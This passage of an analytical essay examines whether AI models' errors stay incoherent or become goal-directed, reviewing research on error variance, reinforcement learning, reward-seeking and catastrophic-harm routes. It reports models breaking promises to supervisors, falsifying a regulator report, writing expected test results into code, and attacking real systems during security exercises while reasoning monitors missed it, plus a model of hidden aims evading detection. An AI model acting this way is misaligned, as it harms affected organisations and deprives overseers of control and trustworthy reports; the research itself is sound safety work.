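If the most common answer is correct, *m* and *g* are equal and the score is 100%, however rarely the model makes a mistake. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore counts as maximally incoherent. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the correct answer once scores only 12.5%.

The score for a set of questions is roughly the number of stray answers, those that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models answer ten questions 20 times each. The small model gets five questions right 18 times out of 20 and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other five. It has 10 stray answers and 110 wrong ones, so its score is 9%. The large model gets nine questions right 19 times out of 20 and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth.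 It has 9 stray answers and 29 wrong ones, so its score is 31%. The large model is more accurate and gives fewer stray answers, but its score is more than three times as high.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two answers to a question disagreed and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models than for the smallest. The result was the same on the science questions.

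Hägele and colleagues deliberately chose a ratio to separate the kind of errors a model makes from how many it makes. By that standard, a model that is right eight times out of nine should score high, because it doesn't settle on a wrong answer. They also found similar patterns with a measure based on squared differences, but the same model would score high on that measure too, at 89%. The ratio describes the mix of errors, but the four other measures are more relevant to premise 4, which requires the models themselves to stay unreliable.

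### What the word "incoherence" suggests

RobertM also argued that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent even though it would rarely make errors, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. Another reader pointed out that varied behaviour can be part of a good strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses.

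One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured. The team had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within one run resemble each other. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the team's blog post, which they had written more hastily than the paper, and the team revised the post.

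The wording of *The Hot Mess of AI* also changed. According to the original abstract, the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In the later abstract, their failures become more incoherent, and the measure is called error-incoherence throughout. The researchers kept their prediction that advanced AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

Sohl-Dickstein did not concede the example with the tiny bias. He thought it would be a much better situation than the reverse, because any unintended goal the model pursued would be less likely to persist from one run to the next. He also argued that AI companies work hard to reduce the total number of errors but put no meaningful pressure on the balance between bias and variance. On this view, the remaining errors could stay varied even as models get much better.

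### Whether length stands in for difficulty

Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the link between reasoning length and error-incoherence. To account for this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. Error-incoherence was much higher among the longer attempts, although accuracy was nearly the same.

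Another LessWrong reader thought this still left an alternative explanation, which the experiment can't rule out. For some questions, only one answer may have a short, plausible argument, while several have long ones. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was used. But if the pattern continues, forecasters can rely on it without knowing its cause, and Sohl-Dickstein regarded the link between task length and error-incoherence as extremely robust.

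Whether the trend continues may depend on how hard the tasks are for a particular model. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports a test in which three Qwen3.5 models looked for true-or-false settings that satisfied as many logical conditions as possible. The puzzles had between 10 and 100,000 variables. A score of 0 meant the model did no better than random guessing, and a score of 1 meant it matched a strong conventional program. Results varied little from run to run when a puzzle was trivial or hopeless for the model, and varied most when the average score was about one half.

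*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes a similar pattern in how agents from 11 model families used their tools. Their choices varied least on tasks they always completed and most on tasks they sometimes completed. On tasks they always failed, they tended to take the same wrong approach each time.

If this pattern is general, a model's variance on a fixed task should rise and then fall as the model improves. The hardest questions that Hägele and colleagues used may have been near the peak for the models they tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters, so the increase in variance with size could reverse in stronger models. Failures would still vary if people kept giving models tasks at the edge of their ability, as *Fork-and-Flush* predicts for open-ended research. The tasks on which models are erratic would then get harder over time, while older and easier ones became routine.

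### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a full replication of the experiment on late-2026 models, but two studies measured related things on newer models.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. For a task that an agent completes in a share *p* of its attempts, they define outcome consistency as

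(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably more consistent on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this may be because larger models know more ways to solve a problem.

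This evidence partly supports the hot mess thesis, since it comes from real agents and newer models. But the formula gives a perfect consistency score to a weak model that fails every time. The researchers also didn't find the expected peak at medium difficulty on the general-assistant tasks, where consistency typically rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder, so the pattern in the logic puzzles may not hold for every kind of work.

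Graham and colleagues got a very different result by changing the questions. A model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference, so they wrote 175 short questions for which neither reason would justify varied answers. One asked whether it was fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to 16 models 20 times and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. They then measured the effective number of positions, which is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two positions.

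The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06. Each kept to a single position on 71–94% of the questions. This shows that recent models have stable positions on many important questions, including what they would do if they could copy themselves out of their developers' control. The result doesn't contradict the findings about long tasks, because these were easy questions with short answers, and reasoning was off for most of the models that offered it.

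Models with narrow extra training did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions, and when asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. This weakens the earlier suggestion that such training produces one persistent malicious character; it may instead produce several that don't share a plan. The model had also become worse at school mathematics, so some of its contradictions may reflect general damage. Adding an equal amount of ordinary data to the training restored consistency in two other models trained on politically slanted economics, so developers may be able to avoid the problem.

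### Mistakes and aims

Hägele and colleagues had linked bias to misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM's most important objection was that a model can also be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability. In the artificial test, a small network that stopped short of the lowest point had a large bias, even though it was not heading towards any other point. A fall in bias as networks grow may show only that they are becoming more capable.

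Sohl-Dickstein answered that measured trends in error are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. He added that an AI with a hidden goal would fit the framework as a case of bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. In an exchange with another reader, however, RobertM pointed out that such an AI could look friendly and incoherent while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein is right that the harmful behaviour would count as bias once it appeared, but researchers can't measure that behaviour with a test that never brings it out.

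A more sympathetic reader of the research argued that it still provides a little evidence about models' aims. If training first produced a powerful general planner and only loosely fixed its goal, the planner's failures should look competent and consistent. Varied failures make that kind of training outcome somewhat less likely. The argument is reasonable, but most of the tasks were exam questions and software repairs, where an AI with an unusual goal might have no reason to give a wrong answer.

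Hägele and colleagues also identified a case in which errors could become more systematic. They divided bias into two parts:

Bias = Bias_mesa + Bias_spec.

Bias_mesa is how far the model's average behaviour is from what training rewarded, and Bias_spec is how far the reward was from what the developers wanted. For example, an agent rewarded for passing tests might learn to alter the tests. More capability should reduce both Bias_mesa and variance, but it wouldn't correct a badly chosen reward. Bias_spec would then make up most of the remaining error, so error-incoherence would fall. The researchers think their own tasks had little Bias_spec because the correct results were clear, so they recommend more work on badly specified rewards.

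The measure also combines failures that have different causes. In another response on LessWrong, a writer distinguished agents that lose track of something they read earlier, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that understand the situation and still choose badly. The writer predicted that lost information causes most of the varied errors in long runs, and proposed testing this by repeating the important facts just before the decision, but reported no results. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in their revised blog post that complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings still needs study. The measure also doesn't separate drift from execution failure, which matters for the 7ujun argument because a high score doesn't show whether the agent abandoned its goal or made a mistake while pursuing it.

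### What varied errors mean for the forecast

Premise 4 is that the obstacle will last. Varied errors would support it if they kept better models from finishing long plans, but error-incoherence describes only the mix of errors, and it can rise while the number of errors falls. If the scores in the table of two models came from programming tests, the improved model would fail 10% of the tests instead of 40%, even though its error-incoherence is higher.

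Varied errors are also easier to overcome by trying again. The squared bias is the chance that two independent attempts both fail, so with a second attempt at each failed test, the earlier model would still fail 20% of the tests and the improved model only 2%. A high score is therefore weak support for premise 4 when an agent can check its work and retry. It supports the premise more when a plan depends on a single irreversible action, although a failure there could still do serious harm.

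The result matters more for goals that nobody assigned. If a model pursues one unintended goal in one run and a different one in the next, the runs are unlikely to add up to a long plan. This is the best reason to think that some of GPT-3's incoherence could persist in a useful form. But Hägele and colleagues needed a known correct answer to measure bias, and they scored separate tasks. Testing this argument would require following the same model over many runs to see whether an unintended goal comes back.

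## Whether the push for capability makes systems coherent

The commentator who worried that GPT-3's training might be building a hidden consistency also expected its visible incoherence to go away. The 7ujun interviewee had said that incoherence made GPT-3 worse at its job, and the commentator replied that the usual push for capability would presumably fix it. In steps, the argument against premise 4 is:

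1. Incoherence costs performance.
2. Developers remove what costs performance.
3. So systems become more coherent as they improve.

Training and commercial demand tend to select systems that finish harder and longer tasks. This capability pressure acts on some kinds of incoherence but not others. The makers of the software behind Paul, an always-on agent, changed a default setting because Paul had ignored its user's conversation when it stopped answering to its name. Long coding sessions also made models readier to name a favourite programming language, but developers had little reason to fix this because it hardly affected the work.

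Step 3 is also ambiguous between being steady on assigned tasks and having a single set of aims. Suppose an assistant repairs a program in the morning and drafts a lease in the afternoon. It is steady if it finishes both jobs without losing track. It has a single set of aims only if the same goal of its own, beyond what each user asked for, guides its choices in both. Developers mostly score tasks one at a time, so a model that had one goal while coding and another while drafting would not score lower for it. Capability pressure clearly favours steadiness, but some further mechanism is needed for it to produce a single set of aims.

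### How reinforcement learning selects for steadiness

In reinforcement learning on long tasks, an attempt that wanders off usually fails, and training then weakens whatever led to it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads. It applies to GRPO, a common method in which a model attempts the same task several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a behaviour appears in a share *q* of attempts and has an average advantage of *Ā*, one round of training increases its log-weight, which determines how often the model shows it, by

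Δθ = κη · *q* · *Ā*,

where κη is a constant for the training recipe.

Suppose half of a model's attempts include rereading the plan, and this habit cuts the chance of losing the plan from 2% to 0.1% per step. On a 100-step task, 90% of attempts with the habit succeed, compared with 13% of those without it. On a 10-step task, the rates are 99% and 82%. If training scores each attempt by subtracting the average result and dividing by the standard deviation, attempts with the habit score 0.77 on average on the longer task and 0.29 on the shorter one. The longer task then reinforces the habit about 2.6 times as strongly. If only 1% of attempts at the longer task included the habit, the reinforcement would be nearly 18 times weaker, and if every attempt failed, there would be none.

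The Beam model takes its idea from population genetics, and its developers tested it on behaviours relevant to safety. They could partly predict how common a behaviour would be after reinforcement learning from how common it was before, though some behaviours changed dramatically. Predictions improved when they also accounted for how much training rewarded each behaviour. They did not study persona-switching, but the model should apply to it as long as switching lowers the reward.

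Agents also do better on long tasks when their behaviour is predictable. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that an agent must decide after each setback whether to persist, change its approach, ask for help or give up, and that it decides better if it can anticipate how it will respond to further failure. This is close to Minsky's point that carrying out a plan requires some ability to predict one's own behaviour. When several agents work together, each must also be predictable enough for the others to plan around it.

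Together with the rapid growth in the time horizons METR measures, this is good evidence that the push for capability makes models steadier. Training a model on its own actions also removes some of the planning faults of a pure predictor. But a model could improve in both ways without having the same goals from one task to the next.

### Training for consistency and for character

Developers also train for coherence directly. One method teaches a model to reason the same way whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. It needs no correct answers, because the model's own response without the cue serves as the target. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), training against one such bias also reduced eight others not included in the training. The method can't directly treat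 a bias present in every version of a prompt, such as one caused by the order of options in a multiple-choice question. The options have to appear in some order, so there is no neutral version for comparison. Jhaveri and colleagues cite later work by Irpan and colleagues (2025) among methods that train for the same consistency in a model's outputs or internal states.

This makes a model's answers steadier, but a model could ignore every irrelevant cue and still have no aims of its own.

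Character training comes closer to giving a model traits that last across tasks. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, Anthropic made it an explicit stage of training with Claude 3 to develop traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues expect character training to make models more coherent, and cite Maiya and colleagues (2025) for a published version of the approach.

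Rewarding good traits in one area can improve a model's behaviour in others. In an OpenAI experiment, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than one given the same amount of training on the usual data alone, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When all of the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on other models.

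So at least some models have dispositions that they share across tasks, and training on one task can shift them on all of them. But a disposition such as truthfulness affects how a model does a task without giving it an outcome to work towards. An accountant and a spy-catcher, for example, can both be honest without pursuing a common goal.

A consistent character doesn't require capability pressure either. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and the scores were used as rewards. Sixty training runs from the same starting model produced sixty different results. One version became a Party loyalist, and another identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China. The versions were largely self-consistent, although nothing in the training rewarded skill.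 If this holds for larger models, knowing that training will produce a coherent character does little to help us predict which one.

### Why varied training might favour a single aim

A model trained on many kinds of task could learn a separate trick for each, or one strategy that works on all of them. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what its automated grader will reward and does that.

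Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. If the developer uses them all on one task, training can reward a trick specific to that task up to 10,000 times, and the general strategy just as often. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, training can reward each trick at most 100 times but can still reward the general strategy up to 10,000 times, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over fully to the others.

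*Physics of RL* develops this into a mathematical model. It tracks how often a simulated learner reasons about reward, and how well the learner performs with and without that reasoning. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to become dominant, but with enough variety it does so even from a very low starting level. This result assumes that thinking about reward improves performance on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skill does. The model also leaves out any help that ordinary skill gives to the reward-seeking strategy. Its author advises against taking the details too seriously before anyone has tested them.

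Readers found weaknesses in both assumptions. One suggested that motives tied to a particular context may make the best strategies there easier to find, in which case models would learn context-specific tricks faster. Another pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises very widely but is not a form of reward-seeking. Varied training favours whatever is general, which may be a skill that serves any goal, such as checking one's work. The argument therefore supports the idea that training produces a single goal only if the most useful general strategy is itself a goal.

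Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to make such arguments more rigorous. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use these measurements to check whether variety favours reward-seeking in a given training run.

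Richard Ngo suggested another route to a single aim in *Value systematization* (2023), in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person who disapproves of lying, theft and cruelty might decide that all three are wrong because they cause suffering, and then judge new cases by suffering alone. A model that has learned to write working code, accurate summaries and winning chess moves could similarly come to treat them all as ways of scoring well. Separate habits could then merge without anyone intending it. But people often keep values that don't fit their theories, so an agent may not simplify its values in this way.

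### Whether later checkpoints follow the grader

A reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what models believe about the grader.

They wrote thousands of fictional articles, style guides and meeting transcripts about trivial choices in programming, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model trained on documents in which the grader rewarded single quotes and OpenAI's leadership preferred double quotes. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks that didn't mention the preferences. The measure was

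grader gap = rate of single quotes (grader rewards single) − rate of single quotes (grader rewards double).

A model that follows its developers would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both parties would have a gap near zero. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it did so for the grader and leadership models. The model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on those tasks.

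They then tested four checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to any authority. The gap clearly grew on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on longer tasks in which the model worked as an agent.

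The researchers also replaced the style choices with a choice between honesty and finishing the job. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the job, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report to a regulator.

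This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce something like one aim across many tasks, but it is limited. Apart from the falsified report, the tasks involved programming, on which developers train models extensively, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain range of situations. The same model might follow a grader while coding and try to please the user in conversation. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect by applying the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it, so such training doesn't always have this result.

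A model that seeks reward may also lack a lasting aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as pursuing a high reward on the current episode, meaning its present attempt at a task. Such a model would pursue the same kind of goal in every run, but one run would have no reason to continue another's project. The essay considers several related motives at least as plausible. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that the misbehaviour of current models, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program, is "still somewhat incoherent" but looks increasingly like an effort to perform well in training and evaluation.

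### Coherence that is hard to see

The o3 results also illustrate the commentator's worry about a hidden consistency. If the late checkpoint kept a promise in one run and broke it in the next, a single rule of doing what the grader rewards would explain both actions, though an observer might conclude that the model had two personalities, one honest and one not.

Reading the models' reasoning would probably not have revealed the change. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints from the same run mentioned the grader in 30% and 32% of transcripts. They also report Anthropic's findings about reasoning that models don't write down. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.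 Claude Fable 5's internal activity distinguished tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder to cheat on, and did so more as training continued. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

So the worry was reasonable, and varied outputs are weak evidence that a model has no common aim behind them. But awareness of a grader doesn't show that a model aims to please it, and these researchers found a hidden pattern by testing for that specific pattern.

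### Skill without a single aim

Katja Grace argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the economic demand may be only for weakly goal-directed systems. She imagined a robot built from a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It could reliably produce a useful result in its usual surroundings, but it would not search for strange new ways to produce that result or pursue it in places the rules don't cover. A business might prefer such a robot because it is easier to predict.

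The argument is strongest for routine work. It is weaker for research or running a company, where much of the value comes from finding approaches that no rule covers. A system that does this well has to choose its steps because they lead to the result. But it could do this for whatever result its current user names and have no goal once the job is done.

A system could also steadily pursue aims that it picks up almost at random. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, an essay prompted by the angry outbursts of Bing's chatbot, argues that language models are rational only because they imitate rational writing, and may start to imitate something else at any time. A very capable model might then skillfully pursue a foolish aim because somebody had insulted it. In the comments, the author accepts that more capable models have fewer such failures, but sees no guarantee that the number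 will reach zero in time. The essay describes models that mostly imitated text, and allows that its argument might not hold if training changed substantially. Reinforcement learning on outcomes is such a change, though a few failures could remain.

Customers also pay for models that change character. A company may want one model to be a patient tutor, a blunt code reviewer and the villain in a game. Switching on request is not persona-switching in the sense of premise 1, since somebody asked for it, but demand for it gives developers a reason not to train a model to have one fixed personality. Developers can apparently fix a few limits and still leave the role open. Jagadeesh and colleagues' specially trained model resisted prompts pushing it into harmful roles more than the comparison model did, but prompts to give more helpful health advice improved both models about equally.

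A capable system can be made of several models. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers could provide very advanced abilities through many narrow services. An online shop might use one program to forecast demand, another to set prices and a third to answer complaints, and none of them would need aims beyond its own job. But if the owner connected them to maximise profit, the shop as a whole would pursue an aim that none of its parts has. Narrow parts therefore make it less likely that a single model has unified aims, but researchers would also have to examine the combined system.

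Measurements of current models suggest that their good and bad behaviour is only loosely unified. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on many alignment tests for OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. If a single disposition controlled this behaviour, a model that did well on one test would do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is low but higher than chance would produce. The strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% by chance. These figures compare different models, so they are only indirect evidence about the aims within any one model. Noise in the tests would also lower the correlations.

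### Telling the two outcomes apart

A longer time horizon can't separate steadiness from a single set of aims, because a model with either could finish the task. The two make different predictions about what happens between tasks, when a role changes, and when two goals conflict:

| Observation | If the model is only steady on its tasks | If it has one set of aims |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tasks in fresh runs | Unintended behaviour differs from task to task | The same unintended outcome keeps appearing |
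| A new role | The model's aims change along with its voice | The voice changes but the aims remain |
| An opportunity unrelated to the task | The model ignores it | The model gives up some success on the task to take it |
| A changed belief about what one party wants | Behaviour changes only in similar tasks | Behaviour changes in coding, conversation and research alike |

The last test is the easiest to run now, because researchers could repeat the grader experiment on more tasks outside programming. They would need models from several developers, since the experiment failed to replicate on Olmo 3. The first test is harder because researchers would have to follow one model over many unrelated runs without knowing in advance which outcome to look for.

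The evidence on steadiness leans clearly towards the commentator. Training on long tasks rewards it, developers have fixed failures that drove users away, and models now finish much longer tasks than they did in 2022. Premise 4 is therefore probably false for plans that somebody assigns and can check. The evidence is mixed on whether capability pressure also gives models a single set of aims. Traits spread across tasks, and in one training run a model increasingly followed its grader, but no experiment described here shows a model working towards the same outcome of its own across unrelated tasks. Capability pressure might still produce such a model, especially if training becomes more varied, but a developer could get most of the commercial benefit without it.

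## What incoherence rules out among catastrophic outcomes

Models have become steadier on assigned tasks, but they may still lack a single set of aims. How reassuring this is depends on how an AI system would do large-scale harm. Premise 3 of the 7ujun argument is that a dangerous autonomous system must be able to form and execute long plans. Harm could come about in at least four ways, and they need different kinds of coherence:

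| Route to harm | What has to stay steady | What would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A single run does serious damage | At most, the pursuit of one task for some hours | Drift or execution failure early in the run |
| A model pursues a hidden aim over many runs | The same aim across unrelated tasks | An aim that changes from run to run |
| Many copies act together | A shared aim if they coordinate, and very little if they don't | Copies that want different things or can't predict one another |
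| A person supplies the goal | Competence on each short piece of work | Execution failures that the person can't detect |

Preference incoherence is not in the table because circular preferences mainly spoil a plan when one of the options is giving up.

### Why incoherence might protect people

A system that wanted lasting power over people would have to gather resources, hide what it was doing, and carry on when people resisted. That would probably take many runs, so its aim would have to survive changes of task, persona and context. When Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess thesis in 2023, he argued that the usual story of a misaligned superintelligence assumes much more coherence than any person or institution has shown. He also thought incoherence would be obvious throughout a system's development, whereas a coherent system with a subtly wrong goal might cooperate until the goal conflicted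 with people's interests.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors vary more on longer tasks, and they expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

An accident like this could kill many people, but the AI would not be trying to stop anyone from fixing the problem. The operators could switch it off and investigate without expecting it to mislead them. This kind of incoherence therefore makes recovery easier, but it does not limit the initial damage, which depends on what people have let the AI control.

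### What critics replied in 2023

One reader of Sohl-Dickstein's essay suggested asking how much a system influences its surroundings rather than how coherent its aims are. People are incoherent too, but they build helicopters and roads, which would almost never appear by chance. On this view, any system that is good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous if people can't choose the outcomes.

Sohl-Dickstein's survey ranked the US Congress among the least coherent organisations. Another critic argued that if Congress had the power to achieve almost anything, it could still pursue intermediate goals effectively, even though its members disagree. Someone else pointed out that people often sabotage themselves yet control the fate of gorillas.

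These replies show that a dangerous system need not be perfectly coherent, but even human levels of coherence may be hard to reach. People remember last year's projects, and Congress has laws and staff that outlast any one session. A model that starts each run afresh has no such continuity unless someone gives it a memory or it finds a way to leave records for itself.

Another reply was that an AI too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete with more coherent products, so developers would stop building it. But the pressure to make models more capable mainly favours models that work steadily on assigned tasks, which they can do without a lasting goal.

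### One run that does serious damage

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve a secret piece of information from a practice target. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In each of the seven runs involved, a single instance worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

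Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then accessed a real company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

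These models could form a plan and pursue it for many hours, so they had the ability premise 3 requires, at least within one run. They did not need an aim of their own to do this, as Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also found no coordination with other agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. It attributed the behaviour to recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep trying even when this could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

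The comparison with an industrial accident is therefore only partly right. The models had no hidden plan, but they caused harm by continuing the task when they should have stopped, unlike the AI that was distracted by poetry. Hägele and colleagues had allowed for this kind of failure when they recommended more work on badly specified rewards.

Incoherence seems to have made the harm more likely in one respect. When Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the rest of the run, they were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. The model's judgement therefore depended on context, and during the task it was biased towards the answer that let the work continue.

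Anthropic's pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

Anthropic at first accepted much of what the models wrote. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed three of the incidents in July, described them as closer to operational failures, but the company withdrew that reading in September. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records a critic's complaint that the company had also written to Congress blaming the faulty setup rather than misaligned goals, a letter it later walked back. The models may have had no lasting misaligned goals, but their conduct during the task was still misaligned.

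Variation in outcomes gave little protection. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. In 9 of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took actions that went outside the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

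If a model does something harmful in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful run in *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 9 in 43 runs (21%) are harmful, ten runs have about a 90% chance of including at least one harmful run. A much rarer failure also becomes likely if enough people use the model. At ten million runs a day, a failure that occurs once in a million runs would happen about ten times a day.

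None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and the conditions were unusual because the models were told to attack something and lacked the safeguards of Anthropic's released products. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Such behaviour also occurs outside security exercises. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. The incidents show that a model without a lasting aim can still do real damage by pursuing a goal persistently within a single run. The amount of damage depends on the model's skill and access.

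### A hidden aim pursued over many runs

Incoherence offers more protection when a plan is too long for one run, because the model would then have to pursue the same goal in later runs and work out how far the earlier runs had got.

The protection also depends on whether anyone notices the plan. Suppose it needs *k* contributions from separate runs, a share *r* of runs have the hidden aim, and the rest report the plan with probability *d* each. Any run with the aim can pick up where the last one stopped, and one report is enough to end the plan. The chance that the next contribution comes before a report is *r* / (*r* + *d*(1 − *r*)), so the chance that the whole plan succeeds is

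[*r* / (*r* + *d*(1 − *r*))]ᵏ.

For a plan that needs five contributions, this gives:

| Share of runs with the aim | Other runs report it 2% of the time | Other runs report it 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 44% | 96% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 62% |

These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a hidden aim could cause a catastrophe without being present in every run. With weak oversight and no deadline, an aim that appears in one run in a hundred could be enough. Incoherence protects people here mainly by giving them, or other runs of the model, more chances to discover the plan.

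The formula assumes that the aim appears at random, which may be too optimistic. If a model had a harmful aim only when it worked on AI safety research, it would look inconsistent across its tasks as a whole but could be very consistent on the ones that mattered for its plan.

### Many copies acting at once

To coordinate, copies of a model must share an aim or find a bargain that suits them all, and they must be predictable enough to rely on each other. Having the same weights makes this easier, but copies given different prompts may take on different personas with conflicting aims.

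Control could also be lost without coordination. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model manage budgets for a government, and each makes an error of £1,000. If each error is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the errors mostly cancel out and typically total about £100,000, because the total grows with the square root of the number of copies. If all the errors go the same way, they total £10 million, so varied errors are much safer in this case.

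Many kinds of harm don't cancel out, however. A copy that deletes one hospital's records does not restore another's. If people had handed most of their work to such systems, they might be unable to take it back before the damage spread, even if the systems shared no purpose. In discussions of his essay, Sohl-Dickstein said that losing control of a collection of hot messes seemed worryingly plausible. He was arguing against one catastrophic scenario and did not think incoherence ruled out the others.

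### A person who supplies the goal

A model needs very little coherence when a person supplies the goal and uses the model as a tool. The person can restate the goal at the start of every run, divide the project into short jobs and throw away poor results. Drift then wastes some of the person's time, and variation between results may even help, since one good result in ten attempts can be enough.

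This has already happened with cyberattacks. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including surveillance, fraud, influence campaigns and biological misuse.

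Persona-switching can make misuse easier, because some models answer dangerous questions much more readily when a prompt gives them a cooperative role. A model that kept firmly to a character who refuses to answer them would be less useful to a criminal.

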